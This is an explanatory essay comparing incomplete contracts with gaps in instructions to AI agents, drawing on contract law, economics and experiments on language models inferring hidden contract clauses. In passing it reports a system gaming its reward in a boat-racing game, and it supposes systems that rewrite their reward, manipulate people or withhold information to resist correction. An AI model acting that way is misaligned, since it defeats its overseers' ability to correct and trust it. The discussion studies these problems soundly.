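# Incomplete contracts and the norms that fill gaps in AI agents' instructions

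## Why contracts and instructions to AI agents are incomplete

A contract is an agreement that can be enforced, for example by a court ordering payment or by other traders refusing to deal with whoever broke it. In many contracts one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, as an employee does for a firm. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying goods or editing files, to carry out a task for a person or organisation, which is its principal.

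No contract covers every situation the agent will meet. In *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, Rinehart (2025) traces research on this problem to the economist Herbert Simon, who modelled employment as an incomplete contract in 1951. Later economists, including Oliver Williamson and Oliver Hart, studied what incompleteness implies for ownership and for the residual control right, the right to decide whatever the contract does not settle. People still trade and hire on incomplete contracts because interpretation, default rules, good faith, social norms and courts supply the missing terms.

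Instructions to AI agents have gaps too, and it is much less clear what fills them. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield compare these gaps in detail with those in contracts. Their subject is AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what the people concerned actually value.

### Complete and incomplete contracts

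A complete contingent contract is an idealized, enforceable agreement that specifies what each party must do and what the consequences are in every possible state of the world. If a principal could write one, the agent's incentives would always match the principal's aims.

Real contracts can look complete when they are far from it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a buyer who promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. Read literally, the contract applies whatever happens, so the seller must deliver even if a hurricane destroys the crop, and the buyer must pay even if the peas are rotten. Neither party intended those results. An incomplete contract is therefore one that leaves some contingencies unaddressed, or addresses them in a way the parties did not intend.

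Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) define incompleteness formally in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. They treat a contract as a constraint on the two parties' joint behavior. A pair of strategies complies if it satisfies the constraint with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for bad luck. A contract can then be incomplete in two ways. In under-specification, several quite different pairs of strategies comply, and the contract does not specify which to use. In unanticipated unsatisfiability, events make the constraint impossible to meet, and it is unclear how the parties should act.

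Lawyers distinguish the express terms of a contract, which the parties stated, from its implied terms, which courts and communities treat as part of the agreement even though nobody stated them. A gap is a situation that the express terms don't cover.

### An order for 200 chairs

Suppose a company tells a purchasing agent, an AI agent with access to the company's payment account, to buy 200 office chairs under $150 each by Friday. The express terms fix a product, a quantity, a price ceiling and a deadline. The agent begins its search and meets five situations:

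- A seller offers suitable chairs at $120, without a warranty.
- Another seller lists at $1.40 a chair that costs about $140 everywhere else, plainly because somebody misplaced a decimal point.
- A third seller pays a rebate on each sale to the agent's provider, the company that built the agent and runs it.
- A site with a good offer forbids automated purchases in its terms of use.
- By Thursday only one supplier can still deliver in time, and only if the agent cancels another order that the company has placed there.

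In each of these cases, the agent can complete a purchase that satisfies all four express terms, so the instruction is under-specified. The problem may be worse in the last case, because an implied term against cancelling the company's other orders would leave no way to meet the deadline.

The cases also differ in who stands to lose. A missing warranty or a cancelled order hurts the principal. The pricing error and the ban on automated purchases involve outsiders who never agreed to the instruction. The rebate gives the provider an interest that may conflict with its customer's.

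### The reasons for incompleteness

A better instruction would sometimes have dealt with the items on that list, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield grant that some contracts are just badly drafted. They focus on the causes of incompleteness that remain when the drafter is competent. They collected these causes from the economic literature and paired each with a parallel in the design of reward functions. A reward function is the formula that assigns a value to each action an AI system might take in each state, and the system learns to act in ways that score well on it. The last column below extends the comparison to the chair order.

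| Why contracts are incomplete | The parallel for reward functions | How it could arise in the chair order |
|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight | Designers overlook side effects | Nobody imagined a site that bans automated buyers |
| Cost of thinking and drafting | Cost of engineering and design | The manager thought of warranties and did not bother to mention them |
| Facts that nobody can describe or verify | Rewards that no known technique can implement | "Comfortable for a full working day" is hard to check from a product page |
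| Planned renegotiation | Planned revision of the reward | The manager expects questions on Wednesday |
| Planned completion by a third party | Planned completion by a third party | The company leaves disputes over quality to an arbitrator |
| Strategic silence | Hiding information from the system; a system that protects its current reward | The provider keeps quiet about the rebate |

Limited foresight is the most familiar cause of incompleteness. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to collect points by circling a group of targets without finishing the race. Nobody had thought of that strategy when choosing the reward.

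Parties may foresee a contingency and still leave it out of the contract because writing the clause isn't worth the effort. It may also be better to leave out a term if enforcing it would require expensive evidence or invite disputes and mistaken rulings.

A contract cannot depend on a fact that the parties cannot observe, cannot prove to whoever enforces the contract, or cannot describe without ambiguity. Economists call such facts non-contractible. The equivalent for an AI system is a learning problem that nobody knows how to solve. Researchers have responded with methods that avoid writing the reward by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers a reward from the behaviour of people already doing the task, and other methods predict it from human judgements on a sample of cases.

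Leaving a contract incomplete can also be the better choice. Parties who expect to know more later may prefer to sign a short contract now and negotiate again later, or to leave the open points to a judge who will have seen what happened. AI developers face the same choice when they decide whether to release a system with a rough reward function or wait until they can write a better one. The risk of releasing it early is what the system may do before they improve the reward function.

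Strategic silence is the reason for incompleteness that applies least well to machines, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge. Among people, a party who knows about a missing contingency may keep quiet because raising it would reveal something and worsen the bargain. Both parties may avoid the subject because investigating it would mostly help each gain an advantage over the other. They may even omit a term they could easily write, to keep some leverage over conduct that no contract can govern. Designers do not bargain with a robot over its reward. They do sometimes hide data from a system so that it generalises better, and a sufficiently capable system might withhold information to stop people from rewriting its reward. The chair order suggests a simpler source of strategic silence, since the provider is a company that knows about the rebate and has the ordinary commercial reason not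 to mention it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers should expect errors in the reward and plan for them. Economists made a similar shift when they stopped looking for a complete contract and began to study which incomplete contract is best. One such study found that strong rewards for the measurable part of a job can lead people to put less effort into the rest.

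### The robot and the vase

Contract economics gives advice on how to write an incomplete contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought the more important lesson lay outside the contract, and they illustrated it with a 2016 example from Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across a room. Its designers reward it for each box and train it in a room without obstacles. Later, somebody puts a vase of water in its path. The reward function doesn't penalize knocking the vase over, so the robot goes straight through it.

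Now suppose the principal hires a person on the same terms. Her contract pays her for each box and doesn't mention vases, since there were none in the room when she took the job. She still walks around the vase, because the contract has an implied term that penalises breakage: the principal may deduct the price of the vase or dismiss her, other employers may hear of it, people may criticise her, and she may feel ashamed.

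The same background protects her. If the principal locks her out of the building, no reasonable person will expect her to finish the job. Both sides are willing to sign such a short contract because they know in advance that a fairly neutral process will fill any gaps.

A general rule such as "disturb as little as possible" would not fix the robot's instructions, because the right action changes with the community and the circumstances. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield show this by varying the example. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. But the vase may be sacred to those patients, who believe that breaking it will anger the gods and make recovery less likely. Building a list of values into the robot would not solve the problem either, because the list would be as hard to complete as the contract was.

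They therefore conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to draw on norms from outside the reward function written for a particular task. The robot needs to be able to predict, as the human mover can, which actions the people around it would condemn, and to weigh that condemnation against acting. This differs from learning an individual's preferences, because a norm belongs to a group. Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast call a set of such rules backed by effective penalties a normative social order.

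The paper's evidence is the long record of human contracting, which supports the claim that people need outside norms to make short contracts work. The paper reports no experiments, so its claim that machines need such norms too depends on how well the analogy between people and machines holds.

### Where the analogy strains

A firm that hires a mover must give her a reason to put the firm's interests ahead of her own. Designers choose a robot's goal themselves and can in principle make it match their own, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict of interest still arises whenever the written reward differs from what people want, because the robot acts on the written reward. They call a system *weakly strategic* if this is its only conflict with people. A *strongly strategic* system could also rewrite its reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people, but they described their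 remarks on such systems as speculative.

Even so, the difference weakens one part of the comparison. The human mover avoids the vase largely for fear of losing wages or the job, and the two authors admit that such external penalties seem hard to transfer to a machine. They propose an internal substitute, in which the system assigns a loss to any action it predicts a community would judge wrongful. In a talk summarised by the Foresight Institute, Hadfield explained the idea through Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", the imagined onlooker whose opinion people consult before they act. People acquire that habit over years of being praised and scolded, but designers would have to build it into a machine.

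The 2018 comparison was between contracts and reward functions, but the company in the chair example gives its instruction in a sentence. A reward function assigns a value to every combination of state and action, so strictly speaking it has no gaps. Breaking the vase changes the score by zero, which in effect permits a system that maximises the score to break it. The sentence about chairs leaves out the warranty, and a reader can ask what the omission means. In this respect an instruction in words is closer to a contract than a reward function is. A language model can also draw on the enormous quantities of human writing it learned from to interpret the omission.

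LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, give a reason to expect more from this kind of implicit knowledge than from longer lists of rules. Deep neural networks succeed at tasks, such as translation, that people do by intuition and cannot reduce to a few rules. For a common type of network, the number of simple rules needed to reproduce its behaviour grows exponentially with the number of layers. Errors in explicit rules also matter more when someone is optimising within them. A company that maximises profit within the law tends to end up at the very edge of what is legal, and its lobbying to relax particular laws suggests that those laws limit its profit. If the law is slightly wrong at that edge, the company's conduct will be wrong as well. LaCroix and Bengio prove that the optimum lies at the edge only for linear problems, and concede that it does not hold in general.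 It still fits the case of the $1.40 chair, where an agent that minimises cost under four explicit constraints will go directly to the pricing error.

Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, apply the contract view to language models. They define a contract as an action by the model paired with a reward function that scores the model's output for a given prompt. A user who types a prompt implicitly proposes a contract, and the model implicitly accepts or rejects it. The reward comes from training, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their choices. Those comparisons cover a finite set of cases, and the contract is incomplete outside that set. Familiar results include models that give long answers because length scored well in training, and models that comply with a harmful request when it is phrased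 unusually. Even a short term such as "no harmful bias" leaves open what counts as harm or bias.

This account treats two relationships as one. The developer rewards the model during training, while the user comes later and attaches no reward to the prompt. A purchasing agent seems better described as working under two incomplete contracts, one inside the other. The developer's training shapes how the agent fills gaps in general, and the user's instruction creates the particular gaps it has to fill. In 2018 the developer and the user were usually the same party, and the rebate can arise only because they are now separate.

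Stanczak and colleagues themselves warn that treating alignment as a contract to be completed can lead people to picture a technical drafting job between two well-defined parties and forget everyone else the system affects. They prefer to treat the open terms as a reason to let more people help decide what models should aim for. The chair order is a small example of the problem, since the seller who misplaced the decimal point is not a party to the instruction but has a lot at stake in how the agent reads it.

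### Whether cheap drafting would close the gaps

AI systems might soon remove one of the reasons for incompleteness, because they can draft clauses and think up contingencies at almost no cost. Rinehart argues that they could therefore make contracts more complete by writing terms for remote events that no human would have considered. An assistant could likewise expand the order for 200 chairs into forty pages before the purchasing agent began its search.

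Rinehart tests the idea against a theorem. In *Contractibility Design*, Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) proved that the best contract is coarse even when drafting costs are arbitrarily small. They first posted the paper in November 2023 as "Optimally Coarse Contracts". In their model, an agent chooses an action from a continuous range, such as a level of effort, and the principal can punish a breach only if evidence distinguishes the agent's action from the promised one. The principal decides beforehand which actions the evidence will distinguish. The front-end costs of foreseeing contingencies and drafting come before the agent acts, and the back-end costs of collecting and presenting proof come afterwards.

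With any front-end cost at all, the best contract sorts the infinite range of actions into finitely many classes and permits anything within a class. To see why, take a contract that already distinguishes two neighbouring actions *a* and *b*, and consider a clause that singles out some *z* between them. Corrao and colleagues show that

- the gain from the clause is at most C(b − a)(b − z)(z − a), and
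- its cost is at least c(b − z)(z − a),

where c is the lowest cost of telling any two actions apart and C depends on the parties' payoffs and on how widely agents differ. The gain per unit of cost is then at most (C/c)(b − a). As the contract becomes finer, b − a shrinks and so does that ratio, and once b − a is smaller than c/C the clause costs more than it brings in. A finer clause helps few agents, and each of them only slightly, whereas the drafter has to separate every action just below *z* from every action just above it.

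Back-end costs have no such effect. The principal pays them only for the actions that agents actually take, so these costs behave like production costs, and the best contract still distinguishes infinitely many actions.

The bound on the number of classes does not depend on the stakes, which may explain why billion-dollar contracts contain phrases like "best efforts". Car hire is a small-scale example. Europcar's British terms sort dents in a small car's front bumper into four classes, with no charge below 2 centimetres, one fee for 2 to 5, another for 5 to 15 and a third for anything larger.

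The theorem rules out a complete contract but allows a very detailed one. In the paper's application to procurement, the best number of effort levels is within one of 1 + β²/(12ακ), where κ is the drafting cost for each pair of actions, β measures how steeply the contractor's costs curve upward, and α measures how much contractors differ in productivity. With α and β equal to 1 and κ equal to 1/32, the best contract has four levels. If κ is a hundred times smaller, the formula gives about 268 levels. That is still finite, but anyone who predicted that lower drafting costs would lead to far more detailed contracts would be right.

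The better reply to the objection is that drafting cost was only one of several causes of incompleteness. Corrao and colleagues take the range of possible actions as given, so their model leaves out contingencies that nobody has imagined. Rinehart adds that computation may set limits of its own, and that an AI agent's logs and explanations may not meet legal standards of proof. If the theorem is right, expensive proof would not make contracts coarse, but they would still be coarse where a fact cannot be proved at all, because that fact is non-contractible.

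AI may lower the cost of disputes as well as the cost of drafting. *AI and the law* (2024) describes Quincy, a man buying a used van, who weighs a lawyer's fee for more clauses against the disputes those clauses would prevent, and stops while the contract is still incomplete. If AI makes disputes cheaper too, each clause saves him less, and he may have no reason to write more of them. In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, Hoffman considers consumers who use AI to attack the terms that companies impose on them. Companies could respond with more detail, or with vague standards that are harder to attack from the text alone. Hoffman guesses that they will do some of each, with vaguer grounds for refusing a claim and stricter rules on notice and paperwork, but nobody has data on this yet.

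Some evidence suggests that AI agents leave contracts incomplete even when drafting takes them almost no effort. Sajja and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol negotiate catering contracts in ordinary language for up to 50 rounds. The supplier faced varying degrees of price changes, spoilage and lost deliveries, and the rules prohibited renegotiation after agreement, which should have made contingency clauses valuable. Of the 162 negotiations, 159 ended in a contract, but the agents left out contingency clauses unless the researchers prompted them to include some. In one of the two most uncertain settings, only three of the nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides on average.

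When the researchers did prompt for the clauses, the agents wrote them, but the contracts became hardly more complete or easier to fulfil. This may be partly because the contracts already scored 93.8% on the study's measure of completeness, in a simulated world where only a few things could go wrong. Many more can go wrong in an office-supply market, so the result may not hold there. But there too, an agent that can write a clause at no cost may still not think to write it.

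Automatic enforcement does not remove the difficulty either. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system in which a trusted gateway runs an AI agent's request only after checking a proof that the request complies with a formal contract. Reviewed templates can cover recurring business such as payments and bookings, but the paper acknowledges that translating the parties' intentions into formal terms still takes substantial work, and that enforcement cannot fix an agreement whose terms are wrong. If the chair order were the contract, the gateway would block a chair at $151 but allow the one at $1.40.

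## Inferring the missing term from the text, past dealings and custom

Even careful drafting leaves gaps in a contract. To fill them, courts usually look first at evidence about the particular deal: the rest of the agreement, the parties' earlier conduct and the habits of their trade. Lawyers call a term inferred from this evidence a term implied in fact, to distinguish it from a term implied by law, which attaches to every contract of a certain kind, whatever the parties had in mind.

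### What the rest of a deal reveals

In *The Moorcock* (1889), a ship's owners sued after hiring space at a jetty to unload the ship, which was damaged when it settled on a ridge at low tide. The contract did not mention the riverbed. In the English Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Bowen reasoned that an implied warranty rests on the parties' presumed intention and on reason, and that a court should supply what the deal needs for the "business efficacy" both sides must have intended. The wharf owners were better placed to discover the ridge, but the term the court implied required them only to take reasonable steps to find out whether the riverbed was safe, not to guarantee that it was.

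A later English case, *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939), added another test. It imagines an officious bystander who interrupts the negotiations to suggest a term. If both parties would have snapped "Oh, of course!", the term is part of the contract. The test works for some of the gaps in the order for 200 office chairs. If a bystander had asked the manager whether the agent should leave the company's other orders alone, the manager would have said yes at once. A warranty might fail the test, because the manager might have had to think about the price before agreeing.

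The best-known American inference of this kind is Cardozo's (1917) in *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon*. Lucy, a fashion designer, gave Otis Wood the exclusive right for at least a year to place her endorsement on other people's designs and to market her own, in return for half the profits. She then endorsed fabrics and dresses without him and kept the money. When he sued, she argued that they had no contract because he had never promised to do anything.

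Cardozo conceded that the document contained no express promise by Wood to use reasonable efforts, but he inferred one from its other clauses. Lucy could not use another agent for a year, and her share of the profits was her only pay, so if Wood did nothing she would earn nothing. The agreement stated that Wood had a business organisation suited to the work. He had also promised to account for the money every month and to take out the necessary patents and copyrights, which would have been pointless if he had no duty to bring any money in.

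Three of the court's seven judges dissented, and there is a respectable argument against the inference. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) cites research by Victor Goldberg, who found that Wood had earlier signed a licence for Kewpie dolls with an express best-efforts clause. Wood therefore knew how to write such a clause, and may have left it out of the later contract because he did not mean to be bound by one.

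English courts now imply a term only if it is necessary to make the contract work as a business matter, or so obvious that it goes without saying. It is not enough that the term seems fair, or that the parties would have agreed to it if somebody had suggested it. The UK Supreme Court applied this test in *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Services Trust Company (Jersey) Limited* (2015). The retailer had ended a lease on 24 January 2012 after paying rent in advance up to 24 March, and it asked the court to imply a term refunding the two months it would not use. The judges unanimously refused because the lease was long and professionally drafted, landlords and tenants generally understood that rent paid in advance was not refundable, and the lease worked without a refund. Ashfords' *Supreme Court restates the law on implied terms*, a law firm's note on the case, records that Lord Sumption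 suggested a gentler phrasing in argument, which was that the contract would lack "commercial or practical coherence" without the term.

Judges who apply these tests to simple facts can still disagree. UKSC Blog's *Barton and others v Morris and another in place of Gwyn-Jones (deceased)* (2023) summarises a dispute over an oral agreement. Foxpace, a company, promised Mr Barton £1.2 million if he introduced a buyer who paid £6.5 million for a London property. He found a buyer, but the price dropped to £6 million after the property turned out to be in an area reserved for a railway. Nobody had said what Barton would get if the property sold for less.

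The trial judge awarded him nothing but assessed a reasonable fee at £435,000 in case a higher court disagreed. The Court of Appeal awarded him the reasonable fee, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two. The majority thought that a fee at a lower price would have contradicted the bargain and that no particular sum was obvious. The two dissenters thought that the promise of £1.2 million at one price did not rule out reasonable pay at another. Across the three courts, five of the nine judges would have awarded him a fee.

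American law has moved towards filling more gaps. Speidel (1982), in *Restatement Second*, illustrates the change with a worker who starts a job at a price "to be agreed" before the customer backs out. Under the first Restatement of Contracts, a 1932 summary of the law by the private American Law Institute, there was no contract, because either side could have refused to agree on a price. This was true even if the worker could prove the job's market value. Critics such as Arthur Corbin thought a court should first ask whether the parties meant to conclude a bargain and, if so, try to complete it with reasonable market terms.

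The second Restatement adopted that approach in a new section, § 204. When parties have made a contract but left out a term essential to their rights and duties, the court supplies one that is reasonable in the circumstances. Arbel and Hoffman point out that, under the official comment, the court first looks at the meaning of the document and the probability that the parties would have used a particular term, and turns to community standards of fairness only where there was in fact no agreement.

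### Past dealings and trade custom

The document is often short, and American commercial law therefore admits three other kinds of evidence. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute that US states have enacted with small variations. New York's version of § 1-303, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014), defines them as follows:

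- A course of performance is the parties' conduct under the agreement in dispute. The agreement must call for repeated performance, and the other party must have known what was being done, had a chance to object and let it pass.
- A course of dealing is their conduct in earlier transactions, if it fairly establishes a common basis for understanding what they say and do.
- A usage of trade is a practice that people in a place, vocation or trade observe so regularly that one can expect it to apply to this deal too.

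A court must read this evidence as consistent with the express terms wherever that is reasonable. Where it isn't, the court ranks the evidence in a fixed order of priority, from what is closest to the deal to what is furthest from it.

| Rank | Evidence | A possible example from the chair order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Express terms | 200 chairs, under $150 each, by Friday |
| 2 | Course of performance | The chairs arrive in batches, and the manager has inspected and accepted two batches without a warranty |
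| 3 | Course of dealing | On earlier orders the manager always insisted on a five-year warranty |
| 4 | Usage of trade | Office buyers normally get a two-year warranty |

In this example, the two accepted batches would outweigh the earlier orders. A party who relies on a trade usage must prove it as a fact and give the other side fair notice.

The rule about consistent reading can matter more than the ranking. In *Nanakuli v. Shell*, a Hawaiian paving contractor had a written contract to buy asphalt from Shell, and the contract's price term gave no protection against increases. By local custom, suppliers held the old price for work that a contractor had already bid for. According to Casebriefs, Shell had raised its prices twice before under the contract and had protected the contractor both times. One occasion would not have been enough, but a jury could treat two as a course of performance.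 The court could read the custom as a qualification of the written price, so it did not have to choose between them.

For an AI agent, the equivalent evidence would be the record of the current task, the principal's earlier orders and general knowledge of the market. Under the definition of a course of performance, the other party's silence counts as acceptance only if that party knows about the conduct, a condition that designers could easily miss. A manager who never opens the agent's log has not accepted anything in it, so an agent that treats a lack of complaints as approval may be learning mainly from its own past guesses.

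The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein challenged the factual basis of this part of the Code. According to Arbel and Hoffman, she argued in 1996 that some merchants prefer strict enforcement of the written contract once a dispute reaches a tribunal. In 1999 she reported that usages of trade "may not consistently exist, even in relatively close-knit merchant communities". On her account, the custom a court announces is often a legal fiction.

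If she is right, past conduct can mislead even when the record is accurate. A supplier who overlooks late payment from a good customer may be doing a favour and still want the written deadline enforced if the two fall out. Arbel and Hoffman also cite Omri Ben-Shahar's point that parties who expect courts to bend written terms to fit past conduct will draft clauses to prevent it, which removes much of the apparent gain from flexibility.

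Bernstein's evidence gives a reason to doubt an AI agent's confidence about what "everyone" in a market does, though it concerns only some merchants in some trades and doesn't show that custom is useless as evidence. A language model learned about trade practice from what people have written, and if merchants disagree about a custom, a fluent description of it is weak evidence that it exists. Past leniency can be a favour inside a company too. A finance department may have let several purchases through without a signature and still expect one when the sum is large.

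### Three kinds of silence

How much a court or an agent can infer also depends on why nobody wrote the term down. Arbel and Hoffman distinguish three kinds of silence, building on a 1968 article by Allan Farnsworth.

Sometimes a contract has a gap because of an *unresolved disagreement*. The parties knew that they wanted different things and signed anyway, perhaps using a deliberately vague phrase, such as the "material adverse change" that releases the buyer from a merger agreement. Because the parties had no shared intention to recover, a judge who supplies a term decides a dispute that they chose to leave open. Some scholars therefore think courts should not fill such a gap in the ordinary way.

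In a *deliberate omission*, the parties had a common understanding but didn't think it worth writing down. They may also have kept quiet out of tact. Bernstein observed that each side may fear that proposing a clause will make it look litigious or unwilling to adjust if circumstances change. In these cases the parties had an intention, and the rest of the contract is evidence of it.

An *oversight* means that at least one party never thought about the matter, whether it was an ordinary storm or a container ship stuck across the Suez Canal, so no actual intention on it exists. But the parties did have priorities, and a reader can estimate what they would have agreed from what they bargained over and how they divided other risks in the document. Arbel and Hoffman think both omissions and oversights are recoverable, and they suspect that true gaps, where the parties had nothing in common to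 record, are rare. Nobody has counted true gaps, though, and one can always redescribe an oversight as a decision not to take the time to look for problems.

An instruction to an AI agent usually has one author, but it can still leave a disagreement unresolved because the principal is often an organisation. Suppose the facilities department wants chairs that last ten years, the finance department wants the cheapest chairs available, and the instruction omits durability because the two never settled the question. An agent that infers the answer from old purchase records will side with whichever department placed the earlier orders, perhaps without either department noticing that the agent has chosen for them.

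### The masking experiment

Until recently nobody had measured how much of an unwritten term a reader can recover from the rest of a contract. When a term is missing, there is no text to check the reader's answer against. Surveys show what other people think the parties meant, and the parties themselves have an interest in the outcome by the time anybody asks them. In August 2026 Arbel and Hoffman reported a method borrowed from the training of language models. They took real signed contracts, hid a clause, asked readers to predict its effect and scored each prediction against the clause itself.

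They began with three contracts from a paywalled archive of US court filings, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training:

- An agency had booked a rapper for a European show, and the rapper cancelled after a fall. The hidden clause gave the agency its commission whatever the reason for cancellation, unless the agency had been grossly negligent.
- An injured worker hired a law firm for a percentage of any recovery, and the next day settled directly with the employer for $60,000. The hidden clause entitled the firm to its full percentage.
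- A tea company told its bottle supplier that it expected to need about 110,000 extra bottles and later refused them. The hidden clause let the supplier charge for stock that it held because of a purchase order or a forecast.

Participants saw the rest of the contract, a description of the dispute and four possible answers. They were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six language models that each took the test 20 times. Arbel and Hoffman did not add newer models as they wrote, because those models might have been exposed to the contracts or to news of the study.

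Members of the public chose correctly 55% of the time, a little over twice the rate expected from guessing. Their scores ranged from 32.2% on the rapper's contract to 71.1% on the law firm's. Law students did slightly better overall and the lawyers scored 59%, but the differences among these groups were not statistically significant. The models averaged 88.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes, and the weakest model, GLM 5.1, scored 70%.

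The bottle contract was the exception. The models answered correctly in 84 of 120 runs, better than the lawyers but only about as well as the public and the students. Most of the lawyers who went wrong answered that only signed purchase orders counted. That arrangement is sensible and probably the usual one in the industry, but the lawyers' experience of such contracts misled them here, because these two companies had agreed on something else.

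A follow-up question covered the details of the hidden clause, such as the price the supplier could charge. About 26% of the human readers and 54% of the model runs got both questions right, compared with 6.25% expected from guessing. Of the 84 model runs that answered the first question about the bottles correctly, none got the second one right. In 81 of them the model chose the price printed in the contract's first section, but the hidden clause allowed the current market price or the cost of materials plus storage.

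### Knowledge of the contract and knowledge of contracts

A model could score well on this test without learning anything from the document, because it knows what such contracts usually provide. Arbel and Hoffman checked for this in two ways. When they rewrote each contract to favour the other party, such as the seller instead of the buyer, and kept the questions and possible answers the same, accuracy fell to 60%. When they gave the models only the contract's title and the question, accuracy fell to 68%.

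Guessing among four options would score 25% on average. The models beat that by 63 points with the contract and by 43 without it, which fits Arbel and Hoffman's estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations and one-third from the wording. These figures are averages across contracts that differed sharply. Without the text, the models did no worse on the law firm's contract or on the bottles, but they dropped almost to chance on the rapper's contract.

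Because three contracts is a small sample, Arbel and Hoffman repeated the test on 119 commercial agreements, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, that companies had filed with the US securities regulator. Models prepared the questions as well as answering them. The six models were right 87% of the time, with individual scores between 84% and 92%. Memorization does not explain the result, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did as well on the 112 contracts filed after their training ended as on the whole set.

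| Test | Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three contracts | Members of the public | 55% |
| Three contracts | Lawyers and judges | 59% |
| Three contracts | Six language models | 88% |
| Three contracts, direction reversed | Six language models | 60% |
| Title and question only | Six language models | 68% |
| 119 recent contracts | Six language models | 87% |
| The same, clauses that follow convention | Six language models | 94% |
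| The same, clauses that reverse convention | Six language models | 60% |

The models did best on standard documents such as promissory notes (98%) and credit facilities (95%). They did worst on terms that parties tend to negotiate, including promises to cover the other side's losses (61%), and scored only 76% on employment agreements. Another model classified the clauses as conventional or unusual, so that split is only suggestive. If it is accurate, it implies that about four in five of the hidden clauses were conventional, and that the same models would have scored about 77% on a set with equal numbers of each.

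The models' 60% accuracy on unusual clauses can support either side of the argument. A model that only repeated the convention would have scored close to zero, so the models were learning something from the text. But they were still wrong 40% of the time on clauses where someone had deliberately departed from the norm.

The models tended to make the same mistakes. Fifteen contracts accounted for about three-quarters of the errors. All six models failed on five of these, each of which reversed a usual rule. One was a licence that let the holder pass its rights to anybody without asking the owner. On two of the five, all six models chose the same wrong answer. Across pairs of models, the correlation between errors averaged 0.54. Agreement from a second model therefore adds less assurance than agreement from an independent witness would.

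Arbel and Hoffman got weaker results from a stricter test. To find out whether the four options had been giving the answer away, they collected 145 agreements and asked the models a yes-or-no question about who should win. In an initial set of 60, the models scored 76% from a description of the dispute alone and 82% with the contract as well. The researchers then picked out the disputes that the other models mostly got wrong without the contract. Showing the contract raised accuracy on these from 26% to 49%, and Arbel and Hoffman take this as evidence that the text helped the models. It did help, but 49% on a yes-or-no question is no better than tossing a coin. They also selected these disputes after the fact, and when they tried to predict the difficult disputes in advance, they found no reliable gain.

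The models also tried to reconstruct the hidden provision in their own words, and another model graded their attempts. They succeeded 53% of the time from the description alone and 61% with the contract.

### The critics and the reply

The experiment grew out of an argument over Arbel and Hoffman's proposal, in an earlier article, that courts use language models to interpret contracts. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein replied that no experiment could show such a method to be correct, because there is no accessible ground truth for legal meaning. A programmer can test a model's code by running it, but a judge has nothing to check a model's reading of a contract against. Jonathan Choi tested models on contested legal questions and argued that their judgements depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, the choice of model and how researchers process the output. If so, a litigant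 could keep rephrasing the question until the model gave the desired answer.

Masking is a good but limited answer to Grimmelmann and his co-authors. The parties wrote the hidden clause, so there is a fact about what it provides. But masking only tests terms that existed, and a clause that somebody drafted and signed may leave traces elsewhere in the document, which a term nobody wrote cannot do. In the rapper's contract, for example, another section stated that cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission.

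Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge the difference and think it could make prediction easier or harder. People tend to write down what is not obvious, which would make unwritten terms easier to predict than hidden ones. But parties settle the predictable disputes, so the gaps that reach a court may be unusual.

Arbel and Hoffman's reply to Choi is partly statistical. They reanalysed his figures for 2,000 rephrasings of each of five questions to see how often rewording a question changed the model's verdict. For GPT-4.1, rewording changed the verdict at most 3% of the time on two questions and between 2% and 9% on a third. On the other two, the verdict was close to a coin flip. They add that the models' answers varied about as much as those of individual people, and that human judges are inconsistent too. These results are reassuring for the average case, but less so for the hardest questions, where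 a court would most want help and where rewording the prompt could decide the case. Arbel and Hoffman therefore propose that each side disclose its model and prompt so that the other can challenge them, or that the parties name a model in the contract before any dispute.

The models also face a legal objection that better accuracy would not remove. They predict what the parties probably agreed, which suits the first stage of § 204, where probability is part of the inquiry. But under the English test, a judge could accept that the parties would very probably have agreed to a refund of rent and still refuse to imply one, as the court did in *Marks and Spencer*.

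### From contracts to prompts

An AI agent can't wait until it is as certain as an English court would require. If the instruction doesn't mention a warranty, the agent has to choose chairs with or without one unless it stops to ask, so it needs the best available estimate of what its principal wants. The experiment suggests that language models estimate this well when they have a whole contract to read, but the chair order is only one sentence long.

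The length matters because the clauses of a contract depend on each other. A high price may reflect the risks that one side has accepted, and those risks affect the terms for ending the deal. A reader can therefore infer a missing clause from the others, much as people can restore letters deleted from an English sentence. The price ceiling in the chair order indicates roughly what quality the company wants, but little else in the order bears on warranties or on sites that ban automated buyers.

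The closest parallel in the experiment is therefore the test in which the models saw only a title and a question. Their 68% result doesn't predict how well purchasing agents would do, because those agents face different questions. The more useful finding is that general knowledge was enough for two ordinary deals but almost no help with the unusual one.

An agent may be able to read sources that the models in the experiment lacked, such as earlier orders, the company's purchasing policy and the manager's email. These could make up for a short prompt in the way that a course of dealing makes up for a short contract. Arbel and Hoffman gave the models only the contract, so their figures don't measure how much such sources would help.

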